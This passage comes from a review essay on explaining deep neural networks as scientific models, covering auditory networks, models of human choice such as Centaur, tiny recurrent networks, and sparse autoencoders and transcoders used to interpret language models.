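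Premise 3 of the objection, that training does not determine which solution a network finds, is unusually weak against this kind of explanation. Francl and McDermott's explanation does not require their networks to locate sounds by the same internal steps as a brain. If many different solutions all rely on the first click, the brain's solution probably does too. The ten architectures differed in their layers and filters, which supports this inference, but all of them were convolutional networks, so they were a narrow sample of the possible solutions.

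However, a cause that is enough to produce a trait in a network may not be what produced it in an animal. *Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates "what" and "where" representations* describes a network that learned only to locate sounds. Its middle layer also sorted the sounds into their six types, although the task did not require it. By Kanwisher and colleagues' standard, the need to locate sounds could explain why a brain sorts them by type. But an animal has a separate reason to tell the sound of a predator from that of a stream, and would probably sort sounds even if it never had to locate one.

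Training sounds can also produce a trait that doesn't help the listener. In one of the five pitch experiments, researchers give a high tone the slow rhythm of a low one, so that the rhythm reaches the wrong part of the cochlea. People find the pitch of these "transposed" tones hard to judge. All 400 of Saddler's networks also judged it poorly, including those that had learned the training task badly, whereas in the other four experiments the more accurate networks were also more human-like. Saddler and colleagues suspect that transposed tones produce patterns of nerve activity that natural sounds rarely do, so almost anything that learns from natural sounds will struggle with them. Consistent with this, networks trained on speech and music with the low frequencies filtered out judged the pitch of transposed tones better than that of pure ones. People's difficulty therefore seems to result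 from unfamiliarity, and we need not assume that it helps them hear.

Evolution may not have optimised for the task at all. When Saddler and colleagues replaced the simulated cochlea with filters that the network could adjust, the filters came out different from the ear's, and the networks behaved less like people in two of the five experiments. The need to judge pitch is evidently not enough to explain the cochlea's structure. The researchers suggest that many tasks shaped it, and they treat it as a given. That is reasonable, but it means their answer to the "why" question does not explain the cochlea itself. Some of its features may be accidents of evolutionary history, like the human spine in Bowers's example.

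McDermott's group is less open to the charge that a researcher with a free choice of task, ear and sounds can eventually get any trait to appear. Critics said much the same of the networks with grid cells. McDermott's group picked architectures for their accuracy at the task, not their resemblance to people, and used tasks and sounds that people really encounter. They also reported what happened when they changed the conditions. The precedence effect disappeared when they trained networks without echoes, which is much stronger evidence than its appearance in the original networks, because that could have had many causes.

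The networks also learned from hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled examples, whereas no animal is told the exact angle of every sound it hears. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* explores a more natural alternative, in which a small inborn circuit that can roughly tell left from right trains a larger network. But standard training doesn't separate evolution from individual learning, as Francl and McDermott acknowledge. Their results give a reason for people to trust the first click, but don't show whether people are born doing so or learn to.

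### Simple training, complicated networks

Some researchers think the main thing anyone can hope to understand about a network is how it was trained. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students readily understand that code. Training then produces millions of connection strengths that nobody understands, and Lillicrap and Kording think there may be no short description of them.

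Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and any short set leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect most of what people know to be more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so the brain has to store them.

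Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain develops and changes with experience, asking "how it learns to work" rather than how it works. Nachev and colleagues used the limited size of the human genome to argue that brains must differ in detail. Lillicrap and Kording conclude, more hopefully, that what the genome specifies about anatomy and learning may be simple enough to understand, because it has to fit within that limit.

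The argument is convincing about a person's whole store of knowledge, but much less so about a single ability or trait. Cowley and colleagues, for example, found a short account of how one small network detects dots. Lillicrap and Kording also say that nobody can usefully communicate the training data, because a person told about every picture would still not grasp the whole collection. Yet Saddler and colleagues summarised much of what mattered in theirs. They made artificial tones that matched natural sounds only in their average balance of frequencies and in how those frequencies vary together. Networks trained on these tones still judged pitch in a human-like way. For this trait, much of what the networks learned from 2.1 million clips is that natural sounds have more energy at low frequencies.

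In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) offer a reason why a network might contain no simple rule. They distinguish interpolation, predicting cases that lie among the examples already seen, from extrapolation, predicting cases beyond them. A network with about 180,000 connections can learn to predict points on a sine wave between x = −5 and x = 5 as well as the wave's formula does, but it fails outside that range because it never learned the formula. Hasson and colleagues call this direct fit, and argue that brains learn the same way. An animal that has seen enough varied examples can do without the rule, because nearly everything it meets will lie among them.

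Their main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people, and turns each picture into a list of 128 numbers that is similar for all pictures of the same person. Hasson and colleagues warn that studying those numbers to find out how the network recognises faces can mislead, because their structure may mostly reflect how faces vary in the world. They expect the same architecture to be bad at telling East Asian faces apart if trained only on Western ones, a weakness also seen in people. The cause would be the training pictures, but a scientist who looked only at the 128 numbers might mistake the weakness for a property of the network.

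The pitch results fit this account, since the networks were precise about whatever kind of tone they had trained on. But the claim that brains in general learn by direct fit goes far beyond these results. Hasson and colleagues accept that current networks fall short in some kinds of high-level thinking. People sometimes find rules that apply far beyond the examples they came from, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which Le Verrier used to find Neptune.

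Krakauer (2023), in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, turns this way of thinking into a general principle. Ockham's razor favours the simplest model that fits the facts. Krakauer thinks it works well in physics but badly for living things and societies, which have accumulated too many accidents of history. He proposes "Meta-Ockham", under which the process that generates models should be simple, but the models can be as complicated as they need to be. Natural selection is one such process, since the same logic explains both a bacterium and a mammal. Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to reward, is another.

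If a process can produce almost anything, describing it doesn't explain why it produced one thing and not another. Saddler and colleagues used the same training method to produce both the networks with human-like pitch perception and the networks with the reverse pattern. The networks differed because they were trained on different sounds, so a Meta-Ockham explanation has to describe the environment as well as the learning process. Krakauer also wants scientists to look beyond the process. He compares machine learning to a telescope, which gathers the light that astronomers use to find laws, and says scientists should search their large models for simple regularities. His example is the two-step method that later recovered Newton's law from a graph network.

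### How a solution arose and what it is

Knowing how a network was trained does not by itself explain how it works. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers know an artificial network's wiring, its learning rule and all its training data, yet still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network. The review *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* describes work like Saddler's as addressing why pitch perception is as it is, rather than how the auditory system represents pitch.

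How the brain extracts precise timing from sound is an unsolved problem in the study of hearing. Saddler and McDermott's results suggest that people use this timing to recognise voices, so some part of the brain must extract it. Physiologists have found circuits in animals that compare timing between the two ears, but despite much searching they have not found one that extracts fine timing from a single ear. The networks are a reason to keep looking, but they don't show where to look. Francl and McDermott say their model offers no specific hypotheses about neural circuits.

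Opacity can limit even the "why" explanations. When Saddler and colleagues made the cochlea's filters broader, the networks became worse at judging tones with only high harmonics. The researchers had expected narrower filters to have this effect, but they could not explain why broader ones did. They ruled out the possibility that the architectures simply suited the normal ear better. To go further, they would probably have had to look inside the networks. Explaining a network by its training works best when researchers already have a hypothesis, such as the one about echoes, and can change exactly the condition it concerns.

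How much the gap matters depends on what someone wants to know. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, argues that many disputes about deep networks as models of the brain are really disputes about what counts as scientific progress. An implant designer deciding which features of the nerve's activity to preserve can learn a lot from networks trained with and without them. A physiologist looking for the circuit that extracts the timing needs a description of the solution itself. Psychologists who study how people choose between gambles also want such a description, and some have used deep networks to measure how much their existing theories leave out.

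## Human choice: a network as the standard for simpler theories

Suppose that whenever people choose between two gambles, 70% of them pick the same one. A theory based only on the gambles can predict at most 70% of the choices, because it makes the same prediction for everyone. If it predicts 65%, a better theory could predict another 5%. The remaining 30% come from chance or differences between people, which no theory of this kind could predict. Psychologists call this 70% maximum a noise ceiling.

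Researchers can measure the ceiling on predictive accuracy directly when many people face the same decision. In a board game, most positions occur only once, so some psychologists train a flexible network on a large number of decisions and use its accuracy on new ones to estimate the ceiling. This estimate is a minimum, since a better network might predict more accurately. If the network predicts new decisions better than a readable theory does, the theory must be missing something, and researchers can look for it in the decisions where the two disagree. The black-box objection is weak here because this method doesn't require anyone to understand the network or assume that it works as people do.

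Psychologists have traditionally focused more on whether an effect exists than on how much it helps them predict. In *Putting Psychology to the Test*, Rocca and Yarkoni (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which people imagined holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Whether they imagined having paid for the ticket had a statistically significant effect on how likely they said they were to go. But knowing which version of the scenario a new person had read did not help predict that person's answer.

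### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest earlier dataset. Suppose one pair is a 5% chance of $100 (gamble A) or $6 for certain (gamble B). The oldest theory multiplies each payoff x by its probability p and adds up the results:

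expected value = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ

A is worth $5 and B is worth $6, so people should choose B.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces both quantities with subjective ones:

V = Σ u(xᵢ) × π(pᵢ)

The function u makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before, and it makes losses count for more than equal gains. The function π exaggerates small probabilities. With the curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, $100 has a utility of 57.54 and a 5% chance has a weight of 0.1316, so A is worth 57.54 × 0.1316 = 7.57. B is worth 4.84, so people should choose A.

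Since people don't all choose alike, a further formula turns the two values into a probability:

P(A) = exp(η × V(A)) / [exp(η × V(A)) + exp(η × V(B))]

Here η sets how closely choices follow the values. If η is 0.2, expected value predicts that 45% of people will choose A, and prospect theory predicts 63%.

An unconstrained network takes the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and outputs P(A), perhaps 0.55 here. It doesn't have to calculate a value for either gamble. In prospect theory, A is worth 7.57 whatever the alternative, but in the network the appeal of A can depend on B in any way.

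Peterson and colleagues trained a series of models between these extremes. For expected utility, they let a small network learn the curve u but combined the utilities in the traditional way. For prospect theory, they let networks learn both u and π. The table gives the share of pairs for which each model correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

| Model | What training could adjust | Accuracy |
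|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The curve for payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The curves for payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% |

Prospect theory therefore falls short of the network by only about 2.5 percentage points. The learned curves also resembled the ones theorists had proposed, but exaggerated small probabilities much less than usual. That difference could matter in the example, because people who treated a 5% chance as 7% would value A at 4.03 and choose B.

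Peterson and colleagues relaxed prospect theory's assumptions one at a time to find out what it was missing. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a great deal.

They also looked at the pairs where the older theories did worst compared with the unconstrained network. In many of these, every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other, or the choice was between a likely loss and high uncertainty. This led them to the last model in the table, the mixture of theories. It has one utility curve that treats gains and losses alike and another that gives losses more weight. It also has one probability curve that leaves probabilities as they are and another that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks determine how to blend the curves for each pair, and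 the model uses a fixed choice probability when one gamble is plainly worse.

The mixture closes about three quarters of the gap in accuracy between prospect theory and the unconstrained network. All four curves are easy to read, but the networks that blend them are not, so some of the opacity has moved from how the model values gambles to how it chooses a valuation. Peterson and colleagues could identify the features that best predicted the blend, such as the largest and smallest payoffs, but these features summarize the blending without giving a rule for it.

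On datasets as small as earlier ones, theories written by people generally predicted better than the learned models. The learned models predicted better only when they had more data. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may have kept psychological theories simple. If so, researchers can't take the simplicity of prospect theory as evidence that people choose in a simple way.

### A board game

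Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, applied the method to a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. They had nearly 10.9 million games that people had played against a computer on a phone app.

Kuperwajs and colleagues already had a good, readable model of how people plan in this game. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and searches through the most promising moves and the replies to them. It discards moves that look poor and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The researchers then trained 25 networks of increasing size, until making them larger barely improved the predictions. The largest predicted 41.71% of people's moves, compared with 34.88% for the planning model.

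The planning model's most likely move differed from the player's in about 2.7 million test positions, but many of these were human slips. The positions where the model's predictions differed most from the network's were much more informative, and from these the researchers identified three possible improvements to the model. The first was to add a preference, with no strategic purpose, for opening in a corner, especially the upper left. The second concerned defence, because the model kept missing immediate threats. It favoured attacking moves elsewhere and discarded the defensive ones before examining them. The third was to give weight to patterns that could no longer produce a win because there was no room left to complete them.

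Kuperwajs and colleagues scored the changes with the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the person actually made. Lower is better: the score is 0 when the model was certain of that move and about 0.69 when it gave the move a probability of one half. The planning model averaged 2.17 and the network 1.87. Adding the corner preference and the defensive rule lowered the planning model's average by 0.03, and the third change did not improve it further.

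The researchers had found a real flaw in an extensively tested model, but they closed only about a tenth of the gap. They had to inspect the disagreements by eye and guess at a cause, and their third guess didn't work. The network can show that something is missing and where, but someone still has to think of the explanation.

### One network for 160 experiments

Each of these networks required a huge dataset about a single task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one network, Centaur, to predict choices in many tasks. They wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, including the instructions, what each participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices.

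Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta had trained on text. They kept those parameters fixed and added 0.15% more, which they trained to predict the participants' choices. They used data from 90% of the participants for training, then tested the model on the remaining participants and on experiments that were missing from the training data. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower scores are again better.

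| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice of three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The second test used a task from the training data but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets.

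Some of these comparisons overstate Centaur's advantage. Guessing at random among three options would score 1.10, so the specialised model in the third test did little better than chance. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a different task with two options and did not refit it. They also gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. But Centaur could adjust to an individual's habits using the earlier choices in the transcript.

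Binz and colleagues call Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition" and present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They also report that its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. They expected resistance and recalled an old worry that specialists would attack any unified model like killer bees.

### Removing the task

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tests whether Centaur uses the instructions it receives. The study altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with a command to always choose the option labelled J, and a third kept only the participant's sequence of choices.

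Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false ones. It beat them on two when given only the sequence of choices. However, it did significantly better with the original text in every case. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

Two of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The version without instructions still described every trial, including what the participant chose, what they won and sometimes what they would have won otherwise, so a careful reader could work out much of the task. The order to choose J is a strange test of a model meant to predict a particular person. The transcript showed the participant plainly not obeying it, so a good predictor should have ignored it.

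The result with only the choices is harder to explain away. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, reports the same pattern. Centaur can beat specialised models when the text contains no task, but does worse than them on some tasks when the text omits a person's earlier choices. Much of its advantage therefore comes from regularities in how one choice follows another.

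Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, studied 965 people who repeatedly chose among four doors with slowly changing rewards. A standard model in which people learn from rewards predicted 68.2% of choices. A network given only the previous four choices, without the rewards, predicted 69.9%, and one given both predicted 72.3%. People evidently repeat themselves and follow patterns, particularly when no door is clearly best, and the standard model leaves this out.

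This makes it harder to use a network as a ceiling. Centaur's advantage over a theory of learning may come largely from predicting habits that the theory was never meant to explain. A psychologist should find out what the theory leaves out before revising it to include those things.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes its own choices. A model can predict people's choices well and still fail this test. Suppose one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. People usually repeat their last choice, so a model that always predicts repetition will be right in most rounds. But when it plays by itself, it will keep choosing the same option long after the swap.

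Centaur had something like this problem. In some runs it never switched after the swap, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but came closer to switching as it should. Centaur also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, which it had not been trained on.

Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play by itself in three tasks and reported human-like results. In one, the horizon task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur averaged 54.12 points, people averaged 52.78, and both explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that the number of remaining rounds did not affect its choices the way it affects people's. These findings may be compatible,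 because Binz and colleagues compared overall rewards and levels of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round. The second comparison is closer to what the task was designed to measure.

Other language models may do as well as Centaur without its training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a description of the spaceship task and found that they predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with some differences too small to be statistically significant. Models without the special training could also match brain scans closely. These results undermine the idea that Centaur's success on this task, or its resemblance to brain activity, is evidence that it works like a mind, though they don't make its predictions any worse.

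### Could 70 billion parameters be a theory?

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition because it specifies no mechanism. They point out that it has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. That ratio overstates the problem, since Binz and colleagues adjusted only about 105 million parameters, or ten per choice, and Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data. But ten adjustable parameters for each choice between a few options still give the model a lot of freedom to fit the data.

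Their better argument concerns what a theory rules out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists more easily than short ones, or to recall events better as time passes, so data showing either would count against the theory. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce such data as readily as any other.

This is true of the method more than of the finished model. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a game in which people had to predict the moves either of other people or of an artificial player. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the people and 35% about the artificial player, so it does not fit everything equally well. But the same network trained on the artificial player's moves would probably predict those well instead. The constraint comes from the training data, and nobody has stated it as a claim about the mind.

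Centaur is therefore not a theory of how a person chooses between two options. Its size is not the reason, since a theory could involve billions of parameters if someone proposed what they had in common with the person. The theory behind the 1989 reading network, for example, was a pair of claims about readers. Orr and colleagues say that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first unified model of cognition in an early draft and softened the claim for publication. The published paper describes turning the model into a theory as the next step. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* criticizes the model but calls the Psych-101 data a valuable resource.

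### Networks with one or two units

*Nature* published *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) on the same day as the Centaur paper. Ji-An and Mattar had also worked on Centaur, but here they and Benna made their networks as small as possible. They fitted a separate recurrent network, often with only one to four units, to each animal or person.

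In one experiment, monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. A network with one unit keeps a single number between trials. It updates this number after each trial based on what the monkey chose and whether it was rewarded, then converts it into a probability for the next choice. Ji-An and colleagues adjusted the network's parameters so that it gave the monkey's actual choices the highest possible probability, and tested it on trials they had held back. Networks with one or two units have about 40 to 80 parameters, whereas traditional models of the same tasks have 2 to 10.

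The whole behaviour of a one-unit network fits on a single plot. The horizontal axis is the current preference:

L = ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B)

L is 0 when the monkey is indifferent, 2 when it has an 88% chance of choosing A, and −2 when it has an 88% chance of choosing B. The vertical axis shows the change in L after the trial, and each of the four curves represents one combination of choice and outcome. For example, if the curve for an unrewarded choice of A has a height of −0.5 at L = 2, that trial lowers L to 1.5 and the chance of choosing A to 82%. Where a curve crosses zero, L does not change.

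Different theories predict different plots. If the monkey learns the value of each option from rewards, repeated failures bring it back to indifference, so the curves for unrewarded choices cross zero at L = 0. If it understands that one option is always better, a failure of A is as informative as a success of B, so the curves for those two outcomes coincide. The plot for one monkey looked much more like simple learning from rewards. But its curves bent in ways that none of the traditional models predicted, because the effect of an outcome depended on how strong the monkey's preference already was.

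Premise 3 of the objection, that training does not determine the solution, has much less force here. The monkey's probable choices define both axes, so any two one-variable models that make the same predictions in every situation must have the same plot, whatever their parameters. But the plot describes a strategy, and neurons could carry out the same strategy in many ways.

For networks with two units, Ji-An and colleagues drew arrows on a plane to show how both units change. In the network trained on one monkey's choices, the value of an option that failed moved towards the value of the other option. If the options were worth 0.8 and 0.3 and the first failed, its value would move towards 0.3, whereas in existing models it would move towards zero. The researchers added this rule to a traditional model, which then predicted choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

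Two units were best for predicting the monkeys' choices, and four for mice in a more complicated task. Larger networks did no better. To check the method, Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to simulated animals whose strategies they had written. The networks predicted the simulated choices as well as the true strategies did, and the best networks had the same number of variables as those strategies.

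People were harder to describe. Each had completed only 150 to 200 trials, too few to train even a tiny network, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on everyone's data and used distillation, as Cowley and colleagues did for V4, to produce a small one for each person. The most accurate of these had 5 to 20 units, though networks with two to four units still beat traditional models with the same number of variables. Twenty variables are too many to plot together, so the researchers summarised the larger of these networks with linear equations that only approximate how preferences change. Chirimuuta's trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility therefore partly returns for people choosing among several options, though it nearly disappears for monkeys choosing between two.

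### Programs that propose theories

Researchers can also use a program to generate candidates for the readable theory. Symbolic regression produces formulas, and language models can produce theories in words or code. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain people's choices in an experiment. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. One explanation the model generated was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

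Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, it scored 181.7, but Centaur scored 72.5. They then examined the ten choices on which Centaur most outperformed the rule. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend, in which each positive rating adds

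σ × h + (1 − σ)

to a product's score. Here h is 1, ½, ¼ or ⅛, from the most reliable expert to the least, and σ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the best expert likes only the first product, and the second and third experts like only the other. The first product scores 1. If σ is 0.9, the other scores 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875 and loses, but if σ is 0.5, it scores 1.375 and wins.

The blend scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, with just two adjustable parameters per person. This is the clearest case of Centaur helping people understand something, and it didn't require looking inside the model. However, the researchers seem to have used the same participants, fewer than 100 of them, both to find the pattern and to score the new rule, so a new experiment would be a stricter test.

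*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes to automate the whole cycle. For a chosen task, a model such as Centaur would simulate participants' behaviour, and another program would search for a theory that explains it. The proposal requires continual checks of the simulated behaviour against real people. These checks are essential because a program that studied Centaur after the two options swapped could find a short theory that fit Centaur very well but was false of people.

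Binz and colleagues also hope to learn from what goes on inside Centaur. They suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler parts. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study language models for their own sake.

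## Language models: explaining a network with a larger one

When researchers study a language model for its own sake, the target system is a deep network. They can read every parameter, give the model any text and switch off any part, but they usually can't explain how it arrives at an answer. One popular approach is to train a second network that is easier to interpret. This second network often has many more parts than the first, which seems to make the problem worse, since premise 1 of the objection was that scientists need a model simpler than its target.

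### Neurons and features

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of units called neurons processes each token separately. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by how active it is and adds the result to the token's list.

Anthropic (2023) rejected the approach of working out what each neuron in such a network does, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

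A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activity itself. Suppose the activity is only two numbers long, and the dictionary has features for cats, cars and trees. To score a feature, the autoencoder multiplies each number in the activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the products. It sets any score below 2 to zero. Here is the result for an activity of (4, 3):

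| Feature | Direction | Score | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 | 5 |
| Cars | (0.8, −0.6) | 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 | 0 |
| Trees | (−1, 0) | −4 + 0 = −4 | 0 |

The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity from the values it kept, so 5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (4, 3) again. The first number in the activity is high for both cats and cars, so anyone who looked only at that number would find something like the cat-and-car neuron.

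The method works only if few features are active at once. If a text activates the cat and car features with a strength of 5 each, the activity is (8, 0). The two directions overlap, so each feature scores 6.4 instead of 5, and the rebuilt activity is (10.24, 0), which is 28% too large.

In practice nobody chooses the directions. Training finds them, along with separate weights for the scoring step, by minimising

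loss = squared error of the rebuilt activity + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Researchers then label the features, mostly by reading the passages that activate each one. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the method's assumption that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap. The heading "Inside Every AI Is A Bigger AI, Trying To Get Out" in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* expresses the same idea. Anthropic first tried the method on a single-layer model and later on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

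### Building a replacement

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity but not how the layer produced it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features takes the token's list of numbers at one layer as input and contributes to the output of the neuron blocks in that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the original network's neurons produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

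A transcoder can be much larger than the network it explains. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives the size of one for a network like the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. The transcoder has 24,576 features per layer, and each writes a list of 768 numbers to every layer it contributes to. Features in the first layer write to 12 layers, those in the second to 11, and so on, which adds up to 78 sets of lists:

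78 × 24,576 × 768 ≈ 1.5 billion parameters

That is about 12 times as many as the original network has. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for a model with about 1.2 billion parameters. By a similar calculation, the transcoder has about 20 billion.

Even at this size, the copy is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues compared the 18-layer model with its largest replacement on varied texts, and the two agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

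To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between each neuron block's output and the features' approximation of it. If a block outputs (3, 1) and the features give (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because error terms would correct a bad replacement just as well. The reconstruction errors are also substantial, averaging 21.7% for Haiku, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

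With the errors and attention fixed, the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. If a feature has an activity of 5 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.4, it adds 2 to the later feature's input. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs.

### From Dallas to Austin

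In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". Haiku could have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or memorised a direct link between the two cities.

The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. These features and the Texas features together activated features that make the word "Austin" more likely. The other route went straight from Dallas to Austin.

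Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named a different state capital. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason to expect this swap to produce the capital of California.

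Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of this work by researchers from five organisations. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They also grouped related features by hand.

Some failures happen because the graphs don't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention.

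The replacement may also reach the right output by a different mechanism, the risk described in premise 3 of the objection. Ameisen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by training the transcoder to match the output of every layer, not just the final answer, but they accept that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. For example, one version of the graph for a question about Copenhagen contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but it could hide a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthen each other. When the researchers disturbed the original and the corrected replacement in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

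### Would a short explanation make the model unnecessary?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain a large language model briefly enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, whereas a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model far smaller. They add that a short account would omit the unusual cases for which no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

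This is a strong argument that no short account can cover everything a language model does. Much of what such a model has learned doesn't follow from any general principle, as in Lillicrap and Kording's example of clowns and balloons. But the argument doesn't rule out a short account of one behaviour. "It went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin" is a true and useful description of part of what Haiku did, although nobody could rebuild Haiku from it.

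Engineers may also be unable to find a smaller model even when one exists. For example, Cowley and colleagues found their small models of V4 neurons only by distilling a large one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. This is reasonable, but it also depends on finding short descriptions that hold at a higher level. If their argument showed that no such descriptions exist, it would count against their own proposal.

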